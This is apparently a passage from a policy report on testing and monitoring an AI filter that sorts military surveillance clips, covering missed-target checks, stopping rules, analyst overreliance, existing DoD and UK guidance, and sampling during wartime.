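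A new software version needs tests on targets that people usually miss as well as those they usually find. The Transpara update that Larsen and colleagues studied gave the top score to more screen-detected cancers, but not to more interval cancers.

An automatic stop is safer than leaving the decision to the people who run the filter, because they may have reasons to excuse a week of poor results. Analysts may not notice the failure. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which even doctors trained in AI literacy followed a model's wrong advice.

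Stopping the filter can also lead to missed targets, because analysts who can't view all the data go back to choosing clips by hand and may find fewer targets than a weakened filter would. The agency could first try lowering the threshold, returning to an older software version or stopping the filter for one sensor only. Analysts should also regularly practise working without the filter. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a before-and-after study in which doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, down from 28.4% before they began using AI. The study had no control group, so other changes may explain the drop, but falling back on a method analysts haven't practised is risky in any case.

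### What military guidance already requires

Two military documents cover much of this procedure. The DoD manual applies to AI-enabled systems that the department buys through its acquisition system, whether or not they are weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) expressly includes object detection software for intelligence and surveillance.

| Step | US manual | UK directive |
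|---|---|---|
| Rule, miss and margin | Measures adapted to the mission | Clear performance requirements and "meaningful measures of acceptable performance" |
| Shadow run | Independent, realistic test data | Separate verification data, with unusual cases |
| Blind reading of discarded items | No specific requirement | Expert checks of output that supports risky decisions |
| Comparison with and without the filter | Evaluation of people and machine together | Users take part in testing |
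| Maximum waiting time | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| Stopping | Drift detection, triggers for new tests, and a way back to older versions or safer modes | Monitoring, and removal from use if the system leaves acceptable bounds |

The guidance is strongest on test data and on what to do when a system fails. Under the UK directive, a system that falls outside acceptable limits must stay out of use until officials have reviewed it. That rule can't work for a filter's misses unless someone has set a limit for them and can count them. An expert who checks the filter's output, as the directive recommends for risky decisions, may see only the detections.

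ACEDS reports that judges in US civil lawsuits over Uber and over insulin prices rejected plans to sample only the documents that nobody had reviewed. The judges also required samples of the documents that reviewers had marked relevant and those marked irrelevant. *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (The Future Society & IEEE, 2023) has separate guidance on validating steps that exclude documents and on choosing a sample size. Defence officials could adapt these methods for sensor data, although they would need much larger samples because important clips are much rarer than relevant documents.

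### If a war leaves no time for trials

The on-off comparison needs at least two months, even with three shifts a day, and a commander may fairly object that the enemy will have changed tactics by then. This objection applies much less to the other steps, because a unit can write down the rule and the margin in a day or two and run the classifier over archived clips before the next deployment.

Exercises can provide a complete record of where every vehicle was, which is rarely available in war. If organisers hide 60 vehicles and log their positions, they can count how many the filter discards. They can also let an opposing team try to fool it. The DoD manual includes simulation for conditions that are rare or too dangerous to stage. CNAS adds that safety policies for tests should account for the different risks of uncrewed systems, which would make testing more efficient. But friendly crews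 with friendly equipment may hide differently from the enemy, so a good result in an exercise justifies only cautious initial use of the filter.

Testing can also continue during a war without delaying use of the filter's detections. A unit can use these from the first day because they point to targets that analysts might not have found. It should wait for evidence before it stops looking at the remaining clips or treats an empty result as a sign of safety. If it can't view all the remaining clips, it can reserve one analyst's seat for a random sample of those with low scores. At one minute per clip, a seat staffed around the clock would get through 42,000 clips in about 29 days. The result would be an average for that month, so a drop in performance caused by a new kind of camouflage in the last week could still go unnoticed.
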